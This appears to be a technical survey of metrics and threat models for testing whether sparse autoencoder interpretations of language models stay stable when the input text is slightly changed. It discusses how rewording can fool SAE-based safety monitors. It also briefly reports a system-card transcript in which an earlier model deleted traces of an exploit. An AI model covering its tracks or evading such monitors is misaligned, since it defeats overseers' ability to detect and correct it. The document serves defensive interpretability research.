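# Metrics and threat models for evaluating the robustness of sparse autoencoder interpretations

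## Sparse autoencoders and what it means for an interpretation to be robust

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to turn a language model's internal state into something a person can read. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Individual units in such a model are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. The SAE therefore rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned dictionary, and each direction gets a short description in ordinary language. The interpretation consists of the descriptions of the directions in use at a given token.

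Robustness concerns what happens to that interpretation when the model, the dictionary, or a word in the text changes. People have begun to base safety judgements on these interpretations, and one that changes when the text is trivially reworded is a poor basis for such judgements.

### How an SAE computes its code

An SAE has an encoder, which computes one number for each entry in the dictionary, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from those numbers. For an activation vector x, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the two parts as:

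f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b hold the learned weights, and σ is a selection rule that sets most of the numbers to zero. Each entry of f(x) is a latent, and each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a fixed offset. An SAE has far more latents than the activation vector has entries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. Only a small fraction of latents are non-zero at any one token, and these form the active set. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) examines SAEs for Gemma 2 2B whose active sets range from about 20 to about 200 latents.

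Training usually minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty for using many latents. With a dictionary of fixed size, using fewer latents generally makes the reconstruction worse. The SAE is always an approximation and does not capture some of what the model computes.

The rule that selects which latents are active affects robustness. Suppose the encoder gives five latents the raw scores 4.0, 2.5, 0.6, 0.3 and −1.0. The oldest rule, ReLU, sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest, so four latents are active. TopK keeps the k largest scores, so with k = 2 only the latents at 4.0 and 2.5 are active. JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold θ, sets scores below it to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. With all thresholds at 0.5, three latents are active.

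Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why a threshold helps. A latent's score tends to be high when the thing it tracks is present and low, though not always negative, when it is absent. ReLU lets those weak scores through as false positives. Shifting every score down can remove them, but it also makes the strong scores too small. JumpReLU avoids this by separating the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of how active it is.

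If the third score in the example rises from 0.6 to 2.6, TopK sets the latent at 2.5 to zero, although its own score has not changed. JumpReLU keeps that latent active because its threshold does not depend on other latents' scores. However, JumpReLU is sensitive to small changes near the threshold, where a drop in score from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the latent's value from 0.51 to zero. A ReLU latent's value falls to zero gradually, but a metric that only counts which latents are on or off does not capture this difference. Comparisons between model families also tend to compare different selection rules. For example, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used public SAEs that apply ReLU for GPT-2, JumpReLU for Gemma and TopK for Llama. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit across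 a whole batch of activations during training, and a single threshold for all latents replaces the limit afterwards.

Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died. They reduced the share by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to model the error left by the live ones. In their 16-million-latent SAE, 7% were still dead, which is more than a million. Dead latents can make robustness tests misleading, because a latent that no change to the text will activate looks perfectly stable. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, suspect that dead latents explain the one kind of attack that consistently failed in their tests.

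### Where the labels come from

Training produces numbered latents without names. Tian and colleagues describe the usual procedure for naming them, which is to collect texts on which a latent is active, ask a language model for a short description, or label, of what those texts have in common, and then check whether a second language model can use the label to predict the latent's activity on new text. Hardly anybody reads the labels one by one because there are too many.

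The procedure's weakness is that it starts from texts that activate a latent, which give no evidence about relevant texts that don't. Tian and colleagues give the example of a latent whose activating texts are all harmful requests. The label "harmful requests" would fit all of them even if the latent did not activate on most harmful requests. The scoring can also reward labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues recount an earlier case in which a unit responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every instance of "stop" scored well.

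### One sentence and its latents

Ladner and Althoff work through an example that shows what a reader of an SAE actually sees. The sentence is "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", and the token is "culture". They pass the sentence through Gemma 2 2B, take the activation vector at layer 16 and feed it to a public SAE with roughly 16,000 latents. The labels come from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents. These are the eight strongest, in order of their number in the dictionary:

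| Latent | Label | Still in the top eight after the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 2234 | copyright / licensing | yes |
| 2441 | mold growth and health implications | no |
| 5813 | numerical data and categorization | no |
| 8084 | cultural practices | yes |
| 8610 | data structures, programming, metadata | yes |
| 8753 | neurophysiological concepts | no |
| 11227 | biochemical extraction and analysis | no |
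| 11863 | cellular processes and molecular biology | no |

A reader who sees cell biology, biochemical extraction and mould growth together will probably conclude that the model represents "culture" in its laboratory sense. But the list also includes copyright, which has no visible connection with the sentence, and "cultural practices", which belongs to the wrong sense of the word. Even the unperturbed list therefore supports this interpretation only if one reads it generously.

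The attack in the last column removes all four biological latents. The latents that replace them have labels such as "research methodologies & data analysis" and "accountability & responsibility (professional)". Ladner and Althoff present this in their opening figure as the effect of a synonym, but their appendix supports a weaker claim. They took the activation vectors that the model produces when one word before "culture" is replaced by a synonym ("somebody" for "someone", for instance), and used an optimiser to search all the weighted averages of those vectors for one that suppresses the biological latents. The new list comes from the vector that the optimiser found, and there may be no actual sentence that produces it.

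Researchers use lists like this one to find unexpected information in a model's activations, to steer a model by strengthening one latent, and to trace which parts of a model produce a behaviour. They can also use them for monitoring. Ladner and Althoff imagine a safety auditor who refuses the request about cultures because the biological latents are active, but who would allow it if shown the other list. Monitoring can also cover the model's own conduct. *Section 4b*, an online digest of a system card from the AI company Anthropic, describes an automated pipeline that selected latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking and sampled transcripts from training.

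Latents also serve as evidence in an audit. Anthropic listed SAE features among the practical tools of its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic went further in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one transcript, from an earlier version of that model, latents relating to strategic manipulation were active while the model wrote commands to delete the traces of an exploit. In another, the model ran a database query that was too broad and so saw an answer it had orders not to read. No concerning latents were active as it wrote the query, and Anthropic took this to suggest a genuine accident. That inference is only as good as the latents. If the relevant ones were dead, or active on only some of the occasions their labels describe, the same silence would follow from a deliberate act. (Anthropic did support other parts of its account with a second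 tool, which describes activations in sentences.)

### Three things called robustness

The literature uses one word for three properties, and a result about one of them is easy to misread as a result about another.

Sometimes "robustness" refers to the model's output. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies the effect of inserting an SAE into a running model, and reports that sparser SAEs do more to disrupt adversarial text prepared against the unmodified model. This may be useful as a defence, but it has no bearing on whether the SAE's feature labels can be trusted.

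Li and colleagues, and Ladner and Althoff, measure the robustness of the code, meaning whether roughly the same latents stay active, or stay strongest, when the input changes a little. Whether the label is true is a separate question. A label is true if it describes what activates the latent, and for some purposes it should also give a fair idea of how the latent affects the model. In its Mythos Preview work, Anthropic found that strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop searching for credentials, often because it refused to continue. Someone who saw only the label would probably have guessed the opposite.

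An SAE's code can be stable and still be worthless. Ladner and Althoff describe an extreme case in which the SAE's weights keep the same harmless-looking latents active whatever the input, so the code carries no information about the model. A code that changes when the input is paraphrased can also be correct. In their experiments on GPT-2, the model's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. When the model treats a sentence differently, a faithful SAE's code should change too.

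### Two ways for an interpretation to fail

Li and colleagues give the failures of a code a formal shape. They assume an ideal map from each text to its meaning, c, and compare distances between meanings, d_c, with distances between the corresponding codes, d_z. An interpretation fails if two near-identical meanings have very different codes:

d_c(c₁, c₁′) < ε_c while d_z(z₁, z₁′) > δ_z

It also fails if two very different meanings have near-identical codes:

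d_c(c₁, c₂) > δ_c while d_z(z₁, z₂) < ε_z

The four constants are cutoffs the tester chooses for what counts as close and what counts as far. The culture example is an attempt to cause the failure in which the code changes but the meaning doesn't. The opposite failure would be a request about pathogens that has the same active latents as a question about office morale. Tests need to cover both, because the SAE with the constant code gets a perfect score on every paraphrase, and only a comparison between unrelated texts exposes it.

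Nobody can observe c, so every test needs a proxy for meaning. Li and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one text into another. They assume that distance in meaning grows roughly in proportion to edit distance, but inserting the single word "not" can reverse what a text means.

### Who is doing the changing

A threat model describes what an adversary wants and knows, what they can change, when, and by how much. In the main attacks of Li and colleagues, the adversary wants to push a text's code away from its original or towards that of an unrelated text, or to switch a chosen latent on or off. They have white-box access, meaning they know all the weights of the model and the SAE. They act after the SAE is trained, and can change the text by at most one token but not the weights.

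The adversary in the culture example has the same knowledge and acts at the same moment. The only difference is that it changes the activation vector directly, which someone typing into a chat window cannot do. The region that Ladner and Althoff search contains the vectors of the real paraphrases they built it from, so a list that holds everywhere in the region also holds for those paraphrases. But a list that breaks somewhere in the region may still hold for every sentence a user could write.

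The adversary can be a user, a supplier or the model's developer. A user writes the text that the SAE will interpret, and may word it so that a monitor classifies it as harmless. A supplier provides the training text, the SAE or its labels, and can tamper with them before anyone uses them. The developer trains the model, usually chooses the SAE as well, and may want an interpretation that makes the model look safe. Even without an adversary, people phrase the same request in different ways. Robustness to that variation should be measured by averaging over ordinary wordings, whereas robustness to an adversary requires searching for the worst one.

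Li and colleagues also borrow the terms "cooperative" and "adversarial" from a 2022 paper by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues on explanations of machine-learning decisions. The provider and the reader of an explanation want the same thing in a cooperative setting, but their goals conflict in an adversarial one, as they may when a company explains its own model to a regulator. Li and colleagues' example of the adversarial case, a user who crafts prompts to get past a safety system, fits this definition badly. The user neither provides the explanation nor reads it, and the company that runs the safety system and the staff who watch it are on the same side.

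A threat model is clearer if it separates whether the provider and reader share a goal from whether an outsider is tampering with the SAE's input. Tests that reword the input address tampering by an outsider. They offer little protection against a provider who has chosen the model, the dictionary and the labels, because an SAE made to mislead can remain completely stable when the input is reworded.

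## How much a text may be changed, and how hard one searches

A threat model has to state how much the adversary can change the input, which is harder to measure for text than for images. Someone attacking an image classifier can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see and measure the total change as the straight-line (L2) distance between the two images. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no word lies halfway between "someone" and "somebody". Inserting a word also changes the length of the sequence, so the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers does not apply. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of methods for bounding how fast a network's output can change, uses edit distance for this reason.

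Anyone who tests an SAE has to choose a perturbation budget, meaning a rule for which altered texts count, and decide how thoroughly to search the texts it permits. Either choice can change how robust the same SAE appears.

### Five kinds of budget

Adding "not" before "safe" in "The samples are safe to handle without gloves" reverses the meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence as "You can touch these specimens with bare hands" preserves it. A perturbation budget meant to hold meaning fixed should therefore exclude the first edit and allow the second.

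Edit distance does the opposite. Measured in whole words, the negation is one edit from the original, and the rewrite, which shares no word with the original, is eight. The unit also matters. Li and colleagues count tokens, whereas Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, count characters. Going from "someone" to "somebody" is one edit in words and three in characters. A limit of one or two characters covers little beyond typing errors, while a limit of one token allows any token in the vocabulary at any position. Some work counts only replacements. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for text classifiers, compares two texts position by position, so it cannot count insertions.

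Measuring a change by the share of words replaced adjusts for text length. Li and colleagues use news headlines of 5 to 10 tokens and prompts about art and science of 20 to 30 tokens. Their limit of one changed token is a fifth of the shortest headline but about 3% of the longest prompt, so any difference in results between the two datasets may partly be due to length.

With a sentence-similarity threshold, a second neural network turns each text into a vector, and the tester permits an altered text if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's is above some value, such as 0.9. This can allow complete rewrites. The result also depends on the second network, which may well place a sentence close to its negation because the two share a topic and nearly all their words.

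A fluency limit requires the altered text to read like ordinary language. The usual proxy is the cross-entropy that a language model assigns to the text, or its exponential, perplexity; both are low for predictable text. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied such a limit when generating text that strongly activates a chosen latent, for 205 SAE latents. It kept only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range observed in human writing. The lower bound is needed because text that repeats one word can score very low. On a subset of examples, human ratings of fluency agreed closely with the measure (a correlation of 0.94).

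Fluency does not measure how a changed text relates to the original. In one of Graham and colleagues' examples, a hiker who "packed extra water" becomes one who "chose unsuitable gear". The new sentence is fluent but reverses the point of the old one. That was acceptable for their purpose of finding contexts that change a model's prediction, but it would be a poor test of whether an SAE's code is stable.

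The remaining option is to ask people whether the meaning has survived, which is slow and expensive.

| Budget | Inserting "not" | Complete rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (words) | 1: a small limit admits it | 8: a small limit excludes it |
| Share of words changed | one insertion in a sentence of eight | 100% |
| Sentence similarity | may pass | should pass |
| Fluency | passes | passes |
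| Human judgement of meaning | fails | passes |

Only human judgement sorts both cases correctly. The other four are useful as filters that take little effort to run, or as descriptions of what an adversary can do. A user trying to get past an automated monitor may not care whether the prompt reads well, so a fluency limit could exclude realistic attacks.

### What readers made of adversarial text

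Researchers who attacked text classifiers ran into some of these problems between 2020 and 2023. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sorted the limits in earlier attacks into meaning, grammar, edit distance and whether a reader would become suspicious. It criticized many studies for asking people only how "similar" two texts were. It proposed asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and requiring an average of at least 4 ("Agree").

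Many attacks would have had difficulty meeting that standard. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers tended to disagree that the substituted words preserved the meaning, for every attack and whether or not they saw the context. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers rated meaning preservation at 2.11 out of 4 on average, with averages for individual attacks ranging from 1.7 to 2.67.

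People also found the task hard. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had volunteers try to change words so that a classifier gave the wrong sentiment, and they succeeded in about half of the cases. Other readers judged that only 58% of those successes still had the intended sentiment, so roughly three in ten cases produced a valid adversarial example.

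These numbers describe old attacks on classifiers, and it would be a mistake to apply them to SAEs, but the reason behind them does apply. A search for damaging texts will favour those that stay within the formal limit but change the meaning, because they are the easiest way to do damage.

### Does edit distance track meaning?

Li and colleagues use edit distance as their proxy for meaning. Stated exactly, they assume that the two are proportional within fixed bounds, which mathematicians call a bi-Lipschitz condition:

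L₁ · d_x(x, x′) ≤ d_c(f_c(x), f_c(x′)) ≤ L₂ · d_x(x, x′)

Here d_x is the edit distance in tokens, f_c is the ideal map from a text to its meaning, d_c is the distance between two meanings, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The condition contains four separate claims:

- Every text has a definite meaning, and there is a distance between any two meanings.
- Each edit moves the meaning by at most L₂, so a few edits cannot take it far (the upper half).
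- Each edit contributes at least L₁, so a text many edits away must mean something different (the lower half).
- The same two constants work for every pair of texts.

If a full reversal of meaning is a distance of 1, inserting "not" into the gloves sentence gives d_x = 1 and d_c = 1, so L₂ has to be at least 1. If distances in meaning have a maximum, the upper half can still hold for every pair of texts, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart and L₂ can be set to that maximum. But the upper half then allows a single edit to change the meaning by the maximum distance, so a small budget no longer keeps the meaning nearly fixed.

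The complete rewrite has d_x = 8 and d_c = 0. The lower half requires 8 · L₁ ≤ 0, which is impossible for a positive L₁, so the assumption is false here. If no two wordings mean exactly the same thing, d_c might instead be 0.01, and L₁ could be at most 0.00125. The condition would then rule out almost nothing, because for two texts ten edits apart it would allow any d_c from 0.0125 to 10, on a scale where 1 is already a reversal.

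Searching for a small edit that changes the code a lot requires the upper half, and searching for a distant text with nearly the same code requires the lower half. If distance is measured only by counting edits, the second search would penalise an SAE for giving a sentence and its paraphrase the same code, which a good SAE should do. Li and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem by taking the distant texts from a different category, such as sports headlines compared with business headlines, so the difference in meaning does not depend on the number of edits.

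The upper half lacks this support. Li and colleagues justify their assumption by observing that small changes to a text "typically" shift its meaning only slightly. This is plausible for typical edits, but an adversarial search looks for atypical ones. They also attack every position in the text in turn, including the words that carry the topic, and the code should change if the search replaces "gloves" with "explosives".

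Edit distance is still a good measure of how much an adversary can change a text. It is exact and reproducible, and any text allowed under one budget is also allowed under a larger one. It needs a separate check on meaning, which can be done after the search, when only the winning text for each prompt has to be read.

### The size of the search

With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, about the size of Gemma 2's, there are roughly 3.84 million ways to replace one token in a 15-token prompt. Inserting one token adds about 4.1 million more. If the adversary may replace two tokens, there are about 6.9 trillion possible texts across 105 pairs of positions.

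For ordinary, non-adversarial variation, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions of each input with one token replaced by a synonym, and averaged the results. Fifty versions are a reasonable sample for estimating the effect of a typical synonym, but they provide little information about the worst replacement. If 1% of the 3.84 million possible replacements caused a failure, 38,400 texts would fail, and 50 random draws would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Even if none of the 50 draws failed, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 5.8%, so more than 220,000 texts could still fail. These estimates are generous to the test, because a language model chose the synonyms for being harmless instead of drawing them at random.

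The adversarial search in the same paper tries more changes. At each position, the algorithm uses gradients to pick 300 promising tokens, tries up to 200 candidates, keeps the best and repeats. Over ten rounds it tries at most 2,000 candidates per position, or 32,000 for a 15-token prompt, including one extra attack that appends a token. That is under 1% of the 4.1 million possibilities. The targeted version, which pushes the code towards that of another text, runs for 30 rounds and covers at most a little over 2%. The gradients make these candidates far better than random ones. The synonyms changed the state of none of the individual latents under test, while the search could switch off most of its targets. Li and colleagues still expect that more computing power would produce stronger attacks.

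### Average case, worst case and guarantee

Let D be a measure of damage to the code, such as the share of the strongest latents that disappear. Three different numbers can describe D over the permitted texts, and papers tend to call all of them robustness.

The average over a sample estimates how much damage ordinary variation does, and it is only as good as the match between the sample and real use. The worst case found, Ŵ, is the largest D that a search turned up. A proven guarantee, U, is a number that D cannot exceed anywhere in the budget. If W is the true worst case, then:

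Ŵ ≤ W ≤ U

The worst case a search finds is a lower bound on an SAE's vulnerability. It can prove that the SAE is fragile but not that it is robust, because a longer search might find a worse case. Extending a search can raise Ŵ but never lower it, so two studies' worst cases are comparable only if their budgets and search effort are similar. A paper should therefore state how many candidates its search tried.

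For each of the n + 1 positions, Li and colleagues search for the most damaging token, and their headline numbers are means over positions. A real adversary would choose the best position, so these means understate what one token can do. But some of the damage comes from replacements that changed the meaning of the text, and that part should not count against the SAE.

Trying every possible replacement is a crude way to obtain a guarantee for a one-token budget. One prompt requires about 4.1 million runs of the model up to the SAE's layer, which is a lot of compute but feasible. Testing 200 prompts requires about 800 million runs, and allowing two replacements per prompt makes the approach infeasible.

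Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove their guarantees without enumeration. The margin g is the gap between their classifier's scores for the predicted class and a rival class. They prove that one character edit can change this gap by at most some number G, so the prediction cannot change within g/G edits, rounded down. With a margin of 5 and G = 2, the prediction is safe against two edits. However, G is a product of bounds for each layer, so it tends to be much larger than any change that actually occurs. On AG News, a dataset of news headlines, their small convolutional classifier was provably correct on 38.80% of texts against one character edit, and on 13.93% against two. Language models are far larger and have a different architecture.

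Another route is randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small change to the input provably cannot overturn it. This guarantee applies only to the voting procedure, not to the original classifier. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applied smoothing to models that predict named concepts and then decide from those concepts. Adding more noise could lower the smoothed model's accuracy while increasing its average certified radius (the size of change the guarantee covers), because the average included only inputs that the model had classified correctly.

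### Certified rank and soft stability

Most guarantees of this kind protect predictions, but in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) sought one for saliency maps, which explain a classifier's decision by scoring each pixel of an image by its importance. They measured damage by the overlap between the top K pixels before and after an attack. They thought the true worst case was probably intractable to compute, so they looked for a bound on it.

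Their method averages the saliency map over many noisy copies of the image. Let z be a pixel's averaged score, between 0 and 1, let σ be the size of the noise and let ρ be the largest change the attacker may make, measured as L2 distance. They define:

L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. If L(z) for one pixel is still at least as large as another pixel's score, no permitted attack can lift the other pixel above it. The factor of 2 is there because the attack can lower one score and raise the other at the same time.

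The certified rank of a pixel is the smallest k for which L(z) is at least the k-th largest score in the map. Suppose five pixels have averaged scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.40, and ρ is a tenth of σ. For the pixel at 0.80, L(z) is about 0.74, which is below the third-largest score (0.76) but above the fourth (0.70), so its certified rank is 4. The pixel ranks second now, and no allowed attack can push it out of the top four.

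The bound has to allow for sampling error because the number of noisy copies is finite. With 50 copies of a standard ImageNet picture, two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 before the method could guarantee anything. With 8,192 copies the sampling error became manageable, but the guarantees for ordinary averaged maps were still close to useless. Levine and colleagues got useful guarantees only by changing the explanation so that the top-scoring pixels in each noisy copy were set to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. They also found that training a classifier to resist attacks on its predictions made its explanations almost no more robust. Under attack, 58.5% of the top pixels stayed in place, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary classifier.

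In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose a weaker guarantee that takes less computation. Their explanations are sets of input features, such as image patches or words, that are enough to produce the model's prediction. In one example, a few patches are enough for a model to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more changes the prediction to "coral reef". An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if adding up to r features never changes the prediction. Soft stability instead uses the stability rate τ_r, the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged.

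For any model, N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples are enough to estimate τ_r to within ε with probability 1 − δ. That is 185 samples for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, and about 18,400 for an error of 0.01. If none of the samples changes the prediction, 299 are enough to show at 95% confidence that at most 1% of additions change it.

This last result bounds how often a random addition of features does harm, so Jin and colleagues overstate it when they present it as a way to certify hard stability. An adversary does not add features at random. For a 15-token prompt, a 99% stability rate under one-token replacements would still leave up to 38,400 damaging texts. Soft stability is a well-calibrated measure of the average case, which may be enough for variation among ordinary users. The sampling formula would work just as well for estimating the share of rewordings that keep a latent active.

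### Is there a guarantee for SAE latents?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published proof that an SAE's latents stay the same under a given number of edits to a text.

Part of proving that a small text edit cannot switch off an SAE latent is easy. If a JumpReLU latent's encoder weights form a vector of length 1, moving the activation vector by a distance v changes the latent's score by at most v. A latent with a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 has a margin of 0.1, so it cannot switch off unless the activation vector moves by at least 0.1. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) proves a related result for an older kind of sparse code: if the gap between the active and inactive units is large enough, the inactive ones stay inactive under any sufficiently small change to the input. SAEs still lack a bound on how far one text edit can move the activation vector,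 and finding one requires bounding everything the language model does before that layer. So far, the evidence that small margins matter for text is empirical. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a latent's margin predicts whether it will drop out under paraphrase.

Smoothing would avoid the need for that bound. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) applies it to circuits, the subsets of a model's parts that produce a given behaviour. Researchers identify a circuit from a set of example inputs, and the result can change when they swap a few examples. The method deletes examples at random, runs the identification many times and keeps the parts that appear in more than a fraction τ of the runs. Those parts provably stay in the circuit for any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log(p), rounded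 down, and p is the probability of deleting each example. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5.

The same theorem should apply if one deletes random tokens from a prompt over many runs and decides each latent by a vote across them. But since τ is below 1, the formula gives r = 1 only if p is above one half, so even a guarantee against a single edit requires deleting more than half of the prompt on average. A 15-token prompt would keep about seven tokens, in random places, and the latents that survive the vote may have little to do with the original sentence.

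One recent certificate applies directly to SAEs. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction to bound the original model's expected prediction error. The bound is the sum of the patched model's error, the average change in error that the reconstruction causes, a penalty for inputs that need latents outside a fixed pool, and allowances for sampling. It is tight enough to be informative for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. But it covers only the average error over text from one distribution, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave aside whether individual latents are interpretable. An SAE could get a tight bound even if rewording a sentence changed most of its active latents, as long as both reconstructions led to similar predictions.

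## Counting the change: flip rates, overlap and rank

Averages, worst cases and guarantees all require a measure of damage, D. The simplest measure for an SAE's code is the number of latents that switched on or off. The percentage this represents depends on the denominator, and two plausible denominators can give results more than a thousand times apart for the same pair of texts. Other measures compare which latents are strongest and in what order, and these can also give conflicting results.

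### What counts as a flip

Let S be the active set on the original text and S′ the active set on the changed text, each at one token. A latent flips if it belongs to exactly one of these sets. A loss is a latent in S that is missing from S′, and a gain is a latent in S′ that is missing from S:

losses = |S \ S′|, gains = |S′ \ S|, flips = losses + gains

The two texts may differ in length, so the tester also has to decide which tokens to compare. Li and colleagues append "The previous sentence is about" to every text and use the code at the last token. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) compares codes at a token inside a span that every variant keeps. For passages with no text in common, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) matches each token of one text with the token of the other that shares the most active latents with it,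 then averages the number shared. Because this average is a count, it tends to be higher for SAEs with larger active sets.

Huang and colleagues separate two of the reasons a latent can stop being active in a TopK SAE. In their experiments, the SAE selects the k largest scores and then applies a ReLU. Other latents may outrank the latent, or it may stay among the k largest with a score that is no longer positive, so that the ReLU sets it to zero. A latent can be outranked even if the model represents its subject as strongly as before.

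### The denominator decides the result

Suppose an SAE has 131,072 latents, of which 50 are active on a sentence. After a rewording, 10 of the 50 are off and 10 others are on. The flip rate is the share of some group of latents that flip, and it depends almost entirely on the group:

| Group | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All latents in the dictionary (131,072) | 20 flips | 0.015% |
| Latents active on the original text (50) | 10 losses | 20% |
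| Latents active on either text (60) | 20 flips | 33% |

The dictionary-wide rate is close to useless. If the rewording had replaced all 50 active latents, the rate would still be only 0.076%, and more than 99.9% of latents would count as stable. Doubling the dictionary size would halve the rate even if the same number of latents flipped.

A tester can also pick a few latents in advance. In their tests of individual latents, Li and colleagues choose five per text to suit the aim of the attack, for example the five strongest when the aim is to switch latents off. A rate for the strongest latents is not a good substitute for a rate over the whole active set, because weak latents tend to be closer to the cutoff. In Huang and colleagues' data, paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the active latents nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those farthest from it.

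Evaluations should report losses and gains separately because they cause different mistakes. If a monitor watches for latents about pathogens, a loss means a missed warning and a gain means a false alarm. Some changes to a text, such as adding a detail, should also produce gains without losses, but a TopK SAE that always has k active latents must lose one for each one it gains.

### A 2% shift that becomes a drop to zero

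If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 5.0, a 2% fall in its score, from 5.05 to 4.95, sets its value to zero and counts as a flip. Another latent with the same threshold can lose 90% of its value, falling from 50 to 5.05, without flipping.

Mei and Ma measure the size of the change instead. If a(x₀) is a latent's value on the original prompt and a(x_v) its value on variant v, its average response is:

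h = (1/|V|) · Σ_v |a(x_v) − a(x₀)|

If a latent has a value of 12 on the original and 3, 4, 2, 5 and 11 on five variants, its changes are −9, −8, −10, −7 and −1, so h = 7 even though the latent never flips.

This does not by itself solve the threshold problem. The values in the formula are the ones that come out of the selection rule, so the latent that slipped from 5.05 to 4.95 contributes a change of 5.05, although its score moved by 0.10. One remedy is to compare raw scores, but only for latents active on at least one of the texts, since otherwise the small movements of some 131,000 inactive latents could swamp everything else. Another is to weight overlap by magnitude, dividing the sum of each latent's smaller value by the sum of its larger value:

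weighted overlap = Σ min(a, a′) / Σ max(a, a′)

If the activations of the 50 active latents sum to 1,000 and only one latent, with an activation of 5.05, drops out, the weighted overlap is 0.995, but by an unweighted count the active set has lost 2% of its latents.

Magnitude alone doesn't separate a systematic shift from jitter. A latent with changes of +9, −8, +10, −7 and +6 has a larger h than the one above (8 against 7), but it moves in no consistent direction. Mei and Ma therefore keep a latent only if it responds to most variants and most of those responses are in the same direction. With five variants and both cutoffs at 0.8, at least four changes must have the same sign. They score each kind of rewording by the mean h of the strongest latents that pass.

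They applied this to 1,000 prompts and 27 public SAEs for eight language models. In all 27 SAEs, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper moved the selected latents more than punctuation and word edits did. On variants not used for the selection, the selected latents moved in the predicted direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random picks from the same pool of strongly responding latents. Most of the large changes therefore had a stable direction even without the selection. This is some evidence against treating all change in a code as noise, so averaging over many variants of one kind will not necessarily recover the original code.

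When the code feeds a readout, a simple classifier that takes latents as input, a more direct way to weight the changes is by their effect on the readout's score. For a linear readout, the change in score is the sum of each latent's change multiplied by its weight, so a latent with a large weight contributes little if it barely changes. Mei and Ma used classifiers for harmful prompts to compare the latents they had selected with others that had similar readout weights. The selected latents contributed 0.240 on average in Gemma 3 4B, against 0.022 for the others, and 0.370 against 0.022 in Llama 3.1 8B.

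### Overlap, Jaccard, precision and recall

Li and colleagues measure change with what they call the concept overlap ratio. If I_k(z) is the set of the k strongest latents in a code z, the ratio is:

o = |I_k(z) ∩ I_k(z′)| / k

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared latents by the number that appear in either set:

J = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

When both sets have k members and share o·k of them, their union has 2k − o·k members, so the Jaccard similarity is J = o/(2 − o). An overlap of 0.8 is a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, and an overlap of 0.5 is 0.33. Scores from papers that use different metrics have to be converted before they are compared, or an SAE may look fragile merely because it was tested with Jaccard. In the "culture" example from Ladner and Althoff, three of eight latents survived, giving an overlap of 0.375 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.23.

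JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs can have active sets of different sizes on the two texts. Precision and recall then carry more information:

recall = |S ∩ S′| / |S|, precision = |S ∩ S′| / |S′|

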